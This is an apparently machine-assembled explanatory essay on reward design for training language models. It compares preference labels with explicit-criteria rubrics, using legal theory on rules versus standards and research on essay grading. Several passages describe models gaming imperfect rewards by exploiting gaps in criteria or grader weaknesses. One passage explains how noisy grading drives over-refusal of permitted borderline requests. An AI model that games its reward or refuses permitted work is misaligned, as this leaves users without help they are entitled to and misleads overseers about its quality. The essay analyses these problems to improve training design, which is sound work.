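# Precision, auditability and updatability as arguments for explicit-criteria rewards

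## Preference labels and written criteria as two sources of reward

Language models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to answer requests the way the developers want. Much of this later training is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries something, receives a number called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. The reward is easy to define in chess, where it can depend on who wins, but nobody has a formula for scoring an answer to a worried parent, so developers need another source for the reward.

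One source of reward is people's overall preferences. Raters pick the better of two responses, and a neural network learns to predict their picks. The other source is a list of written criteria. Each criterion is a statement about the response, such as "the response contains a short apology", that can be true, false or true to some degree. A grader checks the criteria one at a time, and a program combines the results into an explicit-criteria reward. Rule-based rewards, rubrics and checklists all work this way. Developers who favor this approach expect it to give them finer control over the model and a clearer record of its training than overall preferences do.

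### Training against a reward

The training loop is the same whichever source supplies the number. The developer gives the model a prompt, lets it write several different responses, scores each one, and adjusts the model's parameters so that the higher-scoring responses become more probable. Then comes the next prompt. *RubricArmor* (2026), a paper on generating rubrics automatically, writes the goal in one line:

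$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,s(x,y)\,]$$

Here x is a prompt from a collection D, y is a response that the model being trained writes with its current parameters θ, and s is the score. The goal is to find the parameters that maximize the average score.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained small models on medical, scientific, writing and dialogue prompts. Each training step scored eight responses to each of 64 prompts, then made responses that scored above the average for their prompt more likely and those below it less likely. Over 300 steps, that comes to more than 150,000 scores for one small model. No team of people can read that many responses while the training runs, so preference labels and written criteria both need an automatic scorer. The two approaches differ in how the developer builds that scorer.

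### The preference route

Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that preferences are used because nobody can write down precisely what people want from a model's output. Choosing between outputs is also easier than writing one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 8*, someone who couldn't write a decent poem about an optimistic goldfish can still say which of two such poems is better.

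Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described the classic recipe for collecting preference labels in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors to rank between four and nine responses to the same prompt. A ranking of four responses contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Each pair yields one preference label, which records that a rater judged one response better overall than the other, but not why. Some companies collect finer judgments, for example on an eight-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", but according to Lambert, almost everyone reduces these to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

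To get from labels to scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response has a score r, and that the chance of a rater preferring B to A depends only on the gap between their scores:

$$P(B \succ A) \;=\; \frac{e^{\,r(B)}}{e^{\,r(A)}+e^{\,r(B)}} \;=\; \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(B)-r(A))}}$$

If A and B have equal scores, the chance that B is preferred is 50 percent. It rises to 73 percent if B scores 1 higher and to 88 percent if B scores 2 higher. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score is meaningful only relative to another.

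The scores come from a learned reward model, a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs one number. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a language model with six billion parameters by removing its last layer and training it to produce a score instead of text. Training adjusts the network so that the formula assigns high probability to the choices the raters made. The penalty for each pair is −log P(chosen ≻ rejected), which is about 1.3 when the network scores the rejected response higher by 1 and about 0.3 when it scores the chosen response higher by 1. After training on enough pairs, the network can score responses that no rater has seen, and reinforcement learning can begin.

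Ouyang and colleagues subtracted a penalty from that score before using it to train the model. The penalty grows as the model drifts from its starting point, because a model trained on an imperfect score for long enough will raise the score without getting better. Training on written criteria commonly includes the same safeguard.

### The explicit-criteria route

Here the developer starts from a rubric: a list of criteria, usually with a weight for each, the weight being the number that sets how much a criterion counts. The grader may be a person or an ordinary program (a word counter, say), but for most criteria it is another language model. It reads the prompt, the response and one criterion, and returns a verdict. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the standard way of combining the verdicts, a weighted sum:

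$$r(x,y) \;=\; \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y)$$

Each of the K criteria c_k has a verdict s and a weight w_k. The verdict is often 1 for "met" and 0 for "not met", though some graders return a probability in between.

*RubricArmor* gives every criterion the same weight, so the reward is the share of criteria that the response passes, and seven out of ten earns 0.7. Other designs add criteria with negative weights for things a response should avoid. *EvoRubrics* (2026) sums the weights of all the criteria that a response meets, including the negative ones, and divides by the sum of the positive weights, which makes scores from different rubrics comparable. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* that adding up weights can give quite different patterns of verdicts the same reward. One alternative is to credit a group of criteria only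 when the response meets all of them, but the weighted sum was still the most common choice in September 2026, according to *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

Unlike preference labels, written criteria can be turned into a score without fitting a network. This approach needs people to write the criteria and set the weights, and a grader that applies the criteria correctly.

### One request, scored both ways

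Suppose a volunteer forum moderator shows a model a post that insults an ethnic group and asks whether it counts as hate speech. Many developers would want the model to help. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) used a sample policy under which the model should refuse to write hateful text but should classify it when a user asks. Such a policy is a specification, a written document that sets out how a model should behave. Refusing a request that the specification allows is called over-refusal.

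The model writes two responses. Response A declines in two sentences and adds that the user should be ashamed of sharing such words. Response B correctly labels the post as hateful, then adds six paragraphs on the history of the insult, the forum's likely legal position and the psychology of prejudice.

A rater compares the two responses and prefers B, while a grader checks three criteria. The first two follow definitions from Mu and colleagues. A response "refuses" if it plainly states an inability to comply, and it is "judgmental" if it criticizes the request or the user's values. A response is "long" if it has more than 200 words. This third criterion and all the weights are invented for the example.

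| | Response A: refuses and lectures | Response B: complies at length |
|---|---|---|
| Preference label | rejected | chosen |
| "refuses" (weight −2) | yes | no |
| "judgmental" (weight −1) | yes | no |
| "long" (weight −0.5) | no | yes |
| Weighted sum | −3 | −0.5 |

Both sources rank B above A, so they push the trained model in the same direction on this pair. The preference label records only that the rater preferred B. The rater may have minded the refusal, minded the lecture, or simply liked long answers. After fitting on this label and many others, a learned reward model might score A at 0.4 and B at 1.4, which by the Bradley-Terry formula means that 73 percent of raters would choose B.

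Under the written criteria, the 2.5-point gap consists of 2 points for the refusal and 1 for the lecture, minus half a point for B's length. A response that classified the post in one polite sentence would score 0, higher than both.

These weights suit only this kind of request. If a user asks for a leaflet full of slurs, "refuses" should earn points instead of losing them. A developer therefore needs either different weights for each type of request or a separate rubric for each prompt, and developers use both.

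### From Sparrow to rubric rewards

This line of work starts with Sparrow, a dialogue system that DeepMind described in September 2022. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022), in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, split good conduct into 23 short rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening", and had raters try to make the model break one given rule at a time. A network trained on the results estimated whether a response broke each rule, and the average of its estimates became part of the reward. In December 2022, Anthropic published *Constitutional AI*, in which Bai, Kadavath and colleagues replaced human labels about harm with the choices of a language model that compared two responses using one of about ten written principles. Those choices trained an ordinary reward model that produced a single score, so the criteria were explicit but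 the reward was not. OpenAI's Rule-Based Rewards (2024) removed this intermediate step for safety behavior by using the grader's judgments directly in the training reward. OpenAI had used the method since the launch of GPT-4, according to its *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards*.

Rubrics then spread well beyond safety. Reinforcement learning had worked best where a program could check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, and developers wanted something comparable for medicine, research and writing. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, date the shift toward rubrics as training rewards to 2025 and 2026, when researchers began to convert instructions into checklists and assemble large collections of reusable rubrics. Experts wrote some of the criteria. For HealthBench, a 2025 medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote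 48,562 criteria, nearly ten for each of its 5,000 conversations. Expert labor is expensive, and in much of the work from 2026 language models write the rubrics instead. In *EvoRubrics*, for instance, one model learns to write rubrics while another learns to produce the answers they are used to grade. The publisher Manning, summarizing a textbook chapter on AI feedback, lists rubric rewards among the methods behind many leading training pipelines.

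### Mixed rewards and the four claims

Nearly all of these systems used both sources. Sparrow's reward was the sum of a preference score and the average rule score. Bai and colleagues kept human labels for helpfulness and used written principles only for harm. Mu and colleagues added their weighted sum to the score of a learned reward model. OpenAI recommends combining the two sources for subjective work. For an essay, a criterion can forbid slang, while human feedback covers coherence.

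In the forum example, adding the two scores gives −2.6 for response A and 0.9 for response B. A developer can multiply the criterion score by any number from zero, which leaves only the preference score, to ten, which makes the total depend almost entirely on the criteria.

The two sources also mix before anyone computes a reward. Raters who produce preference labels usually work from written instructions; those for InstructGPT included pages of guidance on what counts as helpful, truthful and harmless. Conversely, Chen and colleagues describe several methods that extract criteria from preference data by identifying what distinguishes the responses raters chose from the ones they rejected. So the practical choice is how much of the reward should come from criteria that someone has written down and a grader checks separately.

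The case for giving written criteria a larger share of the reward rests on four claims. Bai and colleagues made early versions of the first three, and Mu and colleagues argue for the fourth.

- Precision: a developer can change one behavior by writing a criterion for it, and leave the model's other behaviors as they were.
- Auditability: anyone with access to the criteria, the verdicts and the weights can see why a response received its reward.
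- Updatability: when the desired behavior changes, the developer can edit the criteria or the weights without collecting new preference labels.
- Less rater idiosyncrasy: the reward depends less on the personal tastes and habits of whoever happened to do the rating.

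## Rules and standards in legal theory

All four claims favor writing down, before grading begins, what makes a response good. Legislators face a similar choice when they draft a law, and legal writers have argued about it since at least the nineteenth century. A speed limit of 75 miles per hour is a rule. It defines a violation in advance, so an officer only has to read the number on a radar gun. "Drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, so the officer, and later perhaps a jury, has to decide whether a given speed was reasonable.

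Rules and standards differ in degree, as Kennedy (1976) explains in *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*. At one extreme, a law depends on facts that anyone can recognize, such as a person's age. At the other, it refers directly to a goal, such as fairness, good faith or due care, and a judge must find the facts and then assess them against that goal.

### What the words of a rule can settle

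The best-known example in this literature is a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, observed that the rule plainly covers cars, but the word "vehicle" alone does not settle whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or airplanes. Every general word has a core of settled cases and a "penumbra" of debatable ones. In the penumbra, Hart wrote, "someone must take the responsibility of deciding", so a rule reduces the discretion of the person applying it but does not remove it.

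In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) replied with a case from the core of the rule's meaning, in which local patriots want to mount a working Second World War truck on a pedestal in the park as a memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but one has to ask what the rule is for to know whether it forbids the memorial. As Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, Fuller concluded that a rule's language could never determine a legal outcome by itself.

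Schauer's earlier book *Playing by the Rules* (1991) takes a position closer to Hart's. In one example, a restaurant puts up a "no dogs" sign so that nothing will annoy the diners. The rule is over-inclusive because it keeps out quiet, well-trained dogs that would annoy nobody, and under-inclusive because it lets in many other nuisances. A waiter could fix both problems by ignoring the sign and asking each time whether the diners would mind, but then the restaurant would have a standard about annoyance instead of a rule about dogs. On Schauer's account, a rule makes a difference only if people follow it in some cases where its purpose gives them no reason to.

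Kennedy makes the same point with the age of majority. If the law denies legal capacity to people under 21 because young people lack mature judgment, it will exclude some mature teenagers and admit some immature adults. Kennedy calls this a loss of precision in achieving the rule's objective. This sense of precision matters for the first of the four claims, because a criterion can be worded very precisely and still serve its purpose badly.

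### Montana's speed limit without a number

From 1955 to 1974, and again from 1995, Montana used a standard instead of a numerical daytime speed limit, according to the radio station KMPT's *Farewell to the Man Who Gave Montana a Speed Limit*. People called the standard "reasonable and prudent", although the statute used the words "reasonable and proper". Drivers had to consider the traffic, their brakes, the vehicle's weight, the road's grade, width and surface, and the view ahead.

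On a Sunday morning in March 1996, a highway patrol officer followed Rudy Stanko for eight miles along a rural highway and clocked him at a steady 85 miles per hour. Stanko was driving a nearly new Camaro on a dry road with almost no traffic, but the road was narrow and hilly and had no shoulders. The officer ticketed him because he thought 85 was unsafe there. Two juries convicted Stanko, and the case reached the Montana Supreme Court, where Justice Trieweiler (1998) wrote the majority opinion in *State v. Stanko*.

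The officer had never said what speed would have been reasonable, and the state's attorney general told the court, "I cannot give you a number". When a justice asked about a new car on a clear, dry, nearly empty interstate, the attorney general replied that it would depend on the place and, in the end, on the officer's discretion. Montana had about 190 officers on the road and had given them no guideline that specified a speed.

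The court voted four to three to strike the standard down as unconstitutionally vague. Trieweiler's two main reasons were that drivers could not know in advance when they were breaking the law, and that the legislature had handed a policy decision to "policemen, judges, and juries". He also objected that the statute listed its factors without saying how to weigh them against each other, which makes it comparable to a reward rubric with no weights.

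In *State v. Stanko*, the state argued that Stanko's driving was so clearly illegal that he could not challenge the law as vague. The majority answered that 85 miles per hour on an empty road was a debatable case. Justice Regnier wrote in dissent that a court must first ask whether a law reaches constitutionally protected conduct, and then whether it is reasonably clear as applied to the conduct at hand. The court accepted a standard for faster driving. It upheld two of Stanko's other tickets, for 117 and 121 miles per hour, as reckless driving, according to the Flathead Beacon's *The Legendary Montanabahn* (2015), although "reckless" also specifies no speed.

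The legislature then set a limit of 75 mph on interstate highways but kept the standard. Drivers must still keep to a "reasonable and prudent" speed below the limit, as *Montana's Speeding Laws and Ticket Penalties* explains, so 55 mph can be lawful in sunshine and a violation in a snowstorm. The limit's effect on safety is less clear. In 1997, the last full year before the ruling, 265 people died on Montana's roads, the most since the early 1980s, according to the Deseret News' *Sky No Longer the Limit on Montanabahn*. But the Flathead Beacon describes deaths under the standard as mostly in line with earlier trends apart from that year.

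### Predictability, discretion and evasion

The two objections in *Stanko* correspond to the two main virtues that, according to Kennedy, legal writers find in rules. One is certainty, because people who know what will bring a penalty can plan around it. The other is that rules restrain officials, who find it harder to act on bias or favoritism when everyone can see what the rule requires.

Apart from over- and under-inclusion, the standard argument against rules is that people can evade them. The "bad man" of legal writing can "walk the line", as Kennedy puts it, by doing something harmful that the rule doesn't mention. For example, a seller who knows exactly which lies count as fraud can mislead buyers in other ways. Under a standard, the same seller may be unsure where a judge would draw the line and decide to be honest.

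Defenders of rules reply that uncertainty discourages good conduct along with bad. They add that a vague threat may deter less than a mild but certain penalty, because people doubt that anyone will carry out the threat. A clear rule can also make potential victims more careful, as when buyers inspect goods because they know the law won't protect them. Critics respond that most people never learn the rules. Poor consumers don't, and even businesspeople often find it too expensive, so detailed rules can favor people who have lawyers.

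Kennedy concludes that a large set of narrow rules can be less predictable than one broad rule, even if each narrow rule is perfectly clear. A single age of majority for everything is crude but easy to apply. Separate ages for voting, drinking, driving, marrying and signing contracts fit their purposes better, but people start to disagree about which rule governs a borderline case.

### Kaplow's cost argument

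*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) distinguishes rules from standards by when someone works out what the law requires. The legislature does this once for a rule, before anyone acts, while citizens, lawyers and judges do it in each case for a standard. Rules therefore usually cost more to create and standards more to use.

Suppose that a rule costs 1,000 to write and 1 each time someone uses it, while a standard costs 100 to write and 5 per use. After n uses the total costs are:

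$$C_{\text{rule}} = 1000 + n \qquad\qquad C_{\text{standard}} = 100 + 5n$$

After 50 uses the rule has cost 1,050 and the standard 350. At 225 uses both have cost 1,225, and from then on the rule is cheaper. In general, if F stands for the cost of writing and c for the cost per use, the break-even point is:

$$n^{*} = \frac{F_{\text{rule}} - F_{\text{standard}}}{c_{\text{standard}} - c_{\text{rule}}}$$

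The argument favors rules for situations that come up often and in much the same form, such as driving on a highway, and standards for rare or varied ones.

Kaplow also argues that if people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to comply with it than with a standard whose content a court will decide only after they have acted.

### Who decides what a reward means

The instruction "Choose the less harmful response", similar to those Bai and colleagues gave a language model, is a standard. Whoever applies it has to decide what harm is and how to compare, say, an insult with bad medical advice. "Contains no judgmental language" is a rule, or close to one. Whoever wrote the criterion has already decided that tone counts, and the weight sets how much. The grader only has to recognize judgmental language, though there is still a penumbra of unclear cases, such as "Are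 you sure you want to send this?" A 200-word limit leaves the grader nothing to decide, so an ordinary program can apply it.

Writing a rule moves discretion from the grader to the author, who exercises it earlier and usually in a form that others can read. In Montana, it moved from some 190 officers to one legislature. The about 40 contractors who produced the preference labels for InstructGPT were in a position similar to that of the officers before the ruling, although they had more guidance. A single language model grading every response may apply "less harmful" fairly consistently, which would address the complaint about 190 separate judgments. But it would be applying its own idea of harm, which nobody wrote down or voted on.

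A language model can also turn a rule back into a standard when it grades responses. If a response breaks a criterion but seems good overall, the model may pass it anyway, and the recorded verdict will not show that the model ignored the criterion.

The criterion about judgmental language is presumably meant to stop the model from lecturing people. Suppose a user asks for a frank opinion of a plan to lend their savings to someone they met online last week. A good answer criticizes the plan, and under the definition Mu and colleagues used, criticizing a user's request counts as judgmental. If the grader reads the question as a request to endorse the plan, it will penalize the good answer, so the criterion is over-inclusive. It is also under-inclusive, because a four-paragraph lecture on the importance of kindness would pass if it criticized no one. The developer can write separate criteria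 for requests for advice, but then faces Kennedy's problem with the many ages of majority. The grader must first classify the request, and a request for sample insults "for training moderators" could fit two types.

Legal arguments about evasion and deterrence assume people who know the law and think ahead. A model normally doesn't see the criteria during training, but similar effects can arise without any intention on its part. Training reinforces responses that satisfy a criterion even if they don't serve its purpose, so the model can learn to exploit a gap in the wording much as the bad man would. A standard has no such gap in its text, but a model can still learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses.

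The discouraging effect of vagueness has a counterpart in over-refusal. Suppose that a grader gives a helpful answer 1 point if it judges the answer harmless and −2 if it judges it harmful, and that a refusal earns 0. On a borderline request, the grader goes each way half the time. The helpful answer then earns an average of −0.5, so training pushes the model toward refusing. A criterion that clearly placed the request on the permitted side would give the answer 1 point every time. (If it placed the request on the wrong side, the model would refuse just as reliably.)

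### Does frequency favor rules in training?

At first sight, Kaplow's argument strongly supports written criteria, because a grader applies them so often. The small training runs in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* each produced 153,600 scores, far above the break-even point of 225 in the example, and a larger run can produce millions.

A language model is a cheap grader, though, and lower costs per use mean that a rule takes more uses to become cheaper than a standard. If both costs per use fall to a thousandth of their former value, to 0.001 for the rule and 0.005 for the standard, the rule becomes cheaper only after 225,000 uses. The standard would therefore be cheaper for a run with 153,600 scores, but in a run with two million, the rule would cost 3,000 in total and the standard 10,100.

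How often the grader uses each criterion also matters, and many rubrics each apply to only one prompt. If the model writes eight responses per prompt, the grader uses a criterion written for that prompt eight times on each pass through the data. Even at the original prices, the rule would need 29 passes to become cheaper. Kaplow's frequency argument therefore applies much better to general criteria, such as one about tone, than to the thousands of prompt-specific criteria that physicians wrote for HealthBench. Using language models to write rubrics also changes the calculation, because it reduces the 1,000 that the rule costs to write.

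A more basic problem is that the standard may take no more work to apply than the rule. A judge may need days to decide what is reasonable, but a language model can answer "which response is less harmful?" in one call, just as it can answer a narrow question about tone. Checking ten criteria separately may take ten calls. If the rule takes as much work per use as the standard, or more, it will not save work overall, however often it is used.

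Over a million gradings, a difference of one percentage point in the error rate means 10,000 wrong rewards, which can easily matter more than the price of the calls. But frequent use multiplies the mistakes of a badly drafted rule as well as those of a vague standard. A program that enforces the 200-word limit never miscounts, but it still penalizes every good answer that needs 300 words. High frequency is a good reason to spend money on writing and testing the text of a reward, but it favors a rule only where the rule produces fewer wrong rewards, judged by the rule's purpose, than a standard would.

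### General principles and Anthropic's case for judgment

*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of whether a single broad principle, roughly that the AI should do what is good for humanity, could replace the longer, more specific list in *Constitutional AI*. The largest dialogue models tested generalized from the principle and became harmless assistants that expressed no interest in things like power. More detailed lists still gave finer control over particular kinds of harm.

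*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), which interprets these results from a lawyer's point of view, adds that the single-principle model was better at detecting harmfulness than a model trained on human preference labels. It also discusses a warning from Kundu and colleagues that a model interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, which may represent some perspectives better than others, and that developers may find it hard to see the resulting bias before release.

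The finding on finer control gives the precision claim some support, but it concerns wording, since this method does not use an explicit-criteria reward. The models also date from 2023, and the single principle's success depended on model size, so today's much more capable models can probably do more with a general instruction.

Anthropic has since moved toward general guidance for Claude. In January 2026 it replaced a list of principles with a long constitution that gives reasons for its guidance. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that models need to "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules" to use good judgment in new situations. *Claude's Constitution* explains this approach with arguments Kennedy also discusses. It says that rules fail to anticipate some situations and do damage when people follow them rigidly where they don't serve their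 goal, while judgment adapts but gives up some "predictability, transparency, and evaluability".

Another of Anthropic's reasons, that training on a narrow rule might change the model's wider character, has no close parallel in the legal debate. Anthropic fears that if Claude learned always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when that wouldn't serve the user, it might come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

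Anthropic still wants clear rules where mistakes would be so serious that predictability becomes critical, where there is reason to doubt the model's judgment, and where the lack of a firm commitment would give people an incentive to manipulate the model. In the legal argument about evasion, the bad man exploits a rule's fixed boundary. In the third situation, a fixed rule instead makes manipulation harder, because the manipulative user relies on the model's willingness to reconsider.

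These arguments concern how Claude should decide what to do, while a criterion in a reward specifies what a grader should check. A developer could want a model that uses judgment and still train it partly with narrow criteria, so Anthropic's preference doesn't rule out such training. A company's published document also may not match its training. The worry about character does apply to rewards, however, because it concerns what a model learns when training enforces a narrow rule in cases where the rule makes no sense.

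### Courts explain and revise, and rewards do not

The legal comparison fails when someone applies the text, because a court gives reasons and can change the law as it applies it. Trieweiler explained in his opinion what was wrong with Montana's speed law, and the legislature replaced it the following year. Kennedy notes that even under a standard, decisions in particular cases often produce narrower rules, so case law gradually defines "due care".

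A grader may write out its reasoning before giving a verdict, but ordinarily only the score affects the trained model, and the verdict on one response sets no precedent for the next. Stanko could read the statute, argue that it was unfair and appeal twice, but the trained model has no such recourse. If a criterion wrongly penalizes frank advice about lending money to strangers, good answers keep losing the same points no matter how often the mistake is repeated.

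This makes over-inclusion more dangerous in training than in law. A judge faced with the truck on its pedestal can see that the rule shouldn't apply and make an exception. A developer has to look for such cases, work out which criterion is at fault and rewrite it, and revising it partway through training has drawbacks of its own. Until the criterion is fixed, each training step pushes the model a little further toward satisfying it as written.

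## Analytic and holistic scoring in education

Teachers also choose between rules and standards when they mark essays, and researchers can test the choice by having many teachers mark the same essay. In 1912, Starch and Elliott had 142 teachers mark two English papers out of 100, and the marks for one paper ranged from 50 to 97 (Jönsson and Balan, 2018, *Analytic or Holistic*). Brimi ran a similar test in 2011 with teachers trained in assessing writing, and the marks ranged from 50 to 93.

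Burt apparently first proposed written criteria for school compositions in 1920 (Sadler, 2009, *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*). Their main aim was to make markers agree.

In analytic scoring, a marker gives a separate mark on each criterion and a formula combines the marks. In holistic scoring, the marker gives the whole work one mark. In comparative judgment, the marker sees two pieces of work and decides only which is better. An explicit-criteria reward is a form of analytic scoring, and a preference label is a single comparative judgment.

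### One essay, three methods

Suppose a class of twelve-year-olds has to write about whether the school should ban phones at lunch. Mia hands in this:

> My brother looks at his phone all through lunch. At home he does it too now. There is 200 of us in the lunch hall and its the quietest it has ever been. Teachers say thats good. I think we should ban phones at lunch, not becuase of lessons but becuase I would like my brother back.

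Tom gives three sensible reasons in three tidy paragraphs, with no spelling mistakes. One teacher marks both imaginary essays in all three ways.

| | Mia | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Argument, 0–5 (weight 2) | 3 | 3 |
| Organization, 0–5 (weight 1) | 3 | 4 |
| Spelling and punctuation, 0–5 (weight 1) | 1 | 5 |
| Analytic total, out of 20 | 10 | 15 |
| Holistic mark, out of 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Comparative judgment | better | worse |

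Tom wins on the analytic total, and Mia wins under the other two methods. Spelling explains most of the five-point gap, but Tom would still lead 10 to 9 if spelling were left out. The teacher admired Mia's last line, which no criterion covers. A defender of the rubric could reply that the lesson was about building an argument, so a touching last line shouldn't decide the grade.

A marking method can be reliable, valid and useful as feedback, but people often take evidence for one of these qualities as evidence for another. A method is reliable if a second marker, or the same marker a month later, would give the same mark. It is valid if the mark follows the quality it is meant to measure. It gives useful feedback if it shows the student what to improve. Counting the words in a student's essay, for example, is reliable, but it is a poor measure of the argument and doesn't show the student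 how to improve it.

### Agreement between markers

Jönsson and Balan report that most of the assessments covered by Jonsson and Svingby's 2007 review of research on rubrics fell below the usual threshold for acceptable reliability. But the review also concluded, in a passage quoted in *What Is a Rubric?*, that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially if they are analytic and topic-specific and come with sample answers or training for the markers.

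A fairer test of analytic scoring applies both methods to the same texts. *Assessment of writing ability in secondary education* (Schipolowski and Böhme, 2016) did this with texts that 1,365 German eighth-graders wrote for seven tasks. One group of seven raters answered 14 yes-or-no questions about each text, on features such as grammar, coherence and the main arguments. Another group of seven rated each text overall on a five-level scale. Every rater had about 80 hours of training, and pairs of raters independently scored about 200 texts per task.

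The researchers measured reliability on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Reliability was 0.46 for the typical yes-or-no criterion, 0.69 for the overall mark, and 0.73 for the sum of all 14 criteria. Raters agreed so poorly about vocabulary that the researchers dropped it from later analyses.

Adding up marks helps because some of the errors cancel out. The standard formula for this effect, named after Spearman and Brown, gives the reliability of the average of n marks that each have reliability r:

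$$R_n = \frac{n\,r}{1+(n-1)\,r}$$

With 14 marks at 0.46, the formula predicts 0.92, well above the actual 0.73. It assumes that all the marks measure the same thing and that their errors are independent. Neither assumption holds here, because grammar and argument are different things, and a tired or lenient rater may make the same kind of error on several criteria. Fourteen marks from one rater therefore contain much less information than 14 independent marks would.

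In *A Study on Rater Reliability Under Holistic and Analytic Scoring*, Lin and Xiao had 15 raters score 300 scripts from a college English placement test both holistically and analytically. The scoring method significantly affected the ratings, but one rater was enough for a reliability of at least 0.8 under either method.

Jönsson and Balan's own experiment looks more favorable to analytic scoring. They randomly assigned 24 teachers to grade four pupils' English either analytically or holistically. Teachers in the analytic group agreed on 66 percent of the final grades, and those in the holistic group on 46 percent. But "analytic" here meant grading each of four assignments during the semester before settling on a final grade, while the holistic group received all the work at once. The result supports breaking a large judgment into smaller ones, which is not quite the same as scoring by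 criteria. Both groups ranked the pupils very consistently, so the teachers mostly disagreed about where one grade ends and the next begins.

Comparative judgment avoids that problem because nobody has to decide what counts as a 4. A lenient marker and a severe one can still agree that Mia's essay is better than Tom's. Several judges make many such choices, and the Bradley-Terry formula, which developers also use for preference labels, converts them into a score for each essay.

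Around 2012, advocates claimed that comparative judgment was more reliable than rubrics, but later research found this too optimistic for the number of comparisons involved. Across 49 assessments, a reliability of 0.70 required 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 required 26 to 37. For 100 scripts, that means 500 to 700 comparisons to reach 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 to reach 0.90. By the Spearman-Brown formula, four holistic marks per script from raters like those in the German study would also reach 0.90, with 400 marks in total. Much of comparative judgment's high reliability therefore comes from pooling many decisions.

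The comparison is rough, partly because the German raters had so much training and partly because the reliability figures mean different things. *Comparative judgement as a research tool* (Kinnear, Jones and Davies) describes two widely used estimates for comparative judgment alone. One compares the spread of the scores with their margins of error, and the other splits the judgments in half and checks whether both halves produce the same scale.

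Preference datasets usually contain far fewer comparisons per response. When an InstructGPT rater ranked four responses, each response took part in three comparisons, all made by that rater. The reward model therefore depends on patterns learned across many prompts.

### The halo effect

Separate marks are useful only if markers judge the criteria separately. The main obstacle is the halo effect, which Thorndike named in 1920 after reviewing ratings in which the same man's scores for intelligence, industry, technical skill and reliability were very similar. Raters had apparently thought of each person as "rather good or rather inferior" and let that feeling influence every rating, as Humphry and Heldsinger (2014) recount in *Common Structural Design Features of Rubrics May Represent a Threat to Validity*.

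One striking feature of an essay can influence its other marks just as a general impression can. Jansen and colleagues added spelling errors to essays by learners of English and had 51 trainee teachers mark them. The errors also lowered the marks for almost every other quality. If Mia lost a point for argument as well as one for spelling because she wrote "becuase", her mark sheet would lead her to fix an argument that had nothing wrong with it. In a second study, a warning about this bias reduced it.

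Similar marks don't prove bias, however. Pupils who organize their essays well often have good vocabularies too, and two criteria may partly describe the same thing. Eckes and Jin (2022) call this overlap "true halo" and the similarity caused by the rater's bias "illusory halo", and note that the two are hard to tell apart in the data.

Humphry and Heldsinger studied Western Australia's statewide writing test, in which about 200 trained raters each year marked stories by some 87,000 pupils on nine criteria, including an overall judgment. About 55 percent of pupils received the same mark on at least seven of the nine. Total scores bunched around 9, 18 and 27, the totals for all ones, all twos or all threes, so the test mostly sorted pupils into three groups.

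The researchers first suspected that the overall judgment was influencing the other marks. To test this, they gave each rater only one criterion, so that nine people marked each story without seeing one another's marks, but the pattern persisted. They then reworded overlapping criteria, such as "two or more events in sequence" under one heading and "two or more connected ideas" under another, but this helped only a little.

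A new rubric finally removed the bunching. The old one had nearly the same number of levels for most criteria, whether or not raters could tell that many apart. For the new one, a team read about 100 stories and counted the levels they could distinguish, finding seven for vocabulary but only three for paragraphing. The bunching had appeared in five successive years and was absent in the three years after the change.

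Humphry and Heldsinger conclude that equal numbers of levels were the main cause. But the new rubric also replaced several criteria, so the change in levels may not explain all of the improvement. The one-criterion experiment doesn't completely rule out a halo either, because someone marking only punctuation still reads the whole story and forms an opinion of it. Similarly, a language model that checks each criterion in a separate call can't copy one verdict into the next, but each verdict may still be influenced by the rest of the response.

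The old rubric scored 0.96 on a common measure of internal consistency, and the new one scored 0.94. Such reliability scores can mislead, because a halo effect can make marks repeat each other, which raises reliability but makes the marks less informative.

### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Sadler's objection would hold even if markers never made mistakes. It concerns complex work with no single right answer, such as essays, designs and clinical consultations, and has four premises:

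1. Any rubric is a sample from a much larger set of criteria. One collection for written work, assembled from published lists, had more than 50, while a typical rubric has between 6 and 12. Some essays will have important features that the rubric leaves out.
2. Some qualities can't be listed in advance. Markers may be unable to put them into words, or may realize that they matter only when reading a particular piece of work.
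3. Criteria that look distinct on paper overlap in use. By the time a marker has scored coherence and structure, there may be little left for "organization" to describe.
4. Experts don't simply add up what they notice. A weighted sum lets polished presentation compensate for not answering the question, and it ignores qualities that matter more in combination. Even six criteria form 15 pairs.

Sadler argues that analytic and holistic scoring would give different grades to many works even if graders made no errors. Sadler calls this problem indeterminacy: a fixed list of criteria and a formula can't produce the right grade for every work, however clearly the criteria are worded. Sadler adds that holistic grading, done properly, comes closer to the true grade because it can take more into account.

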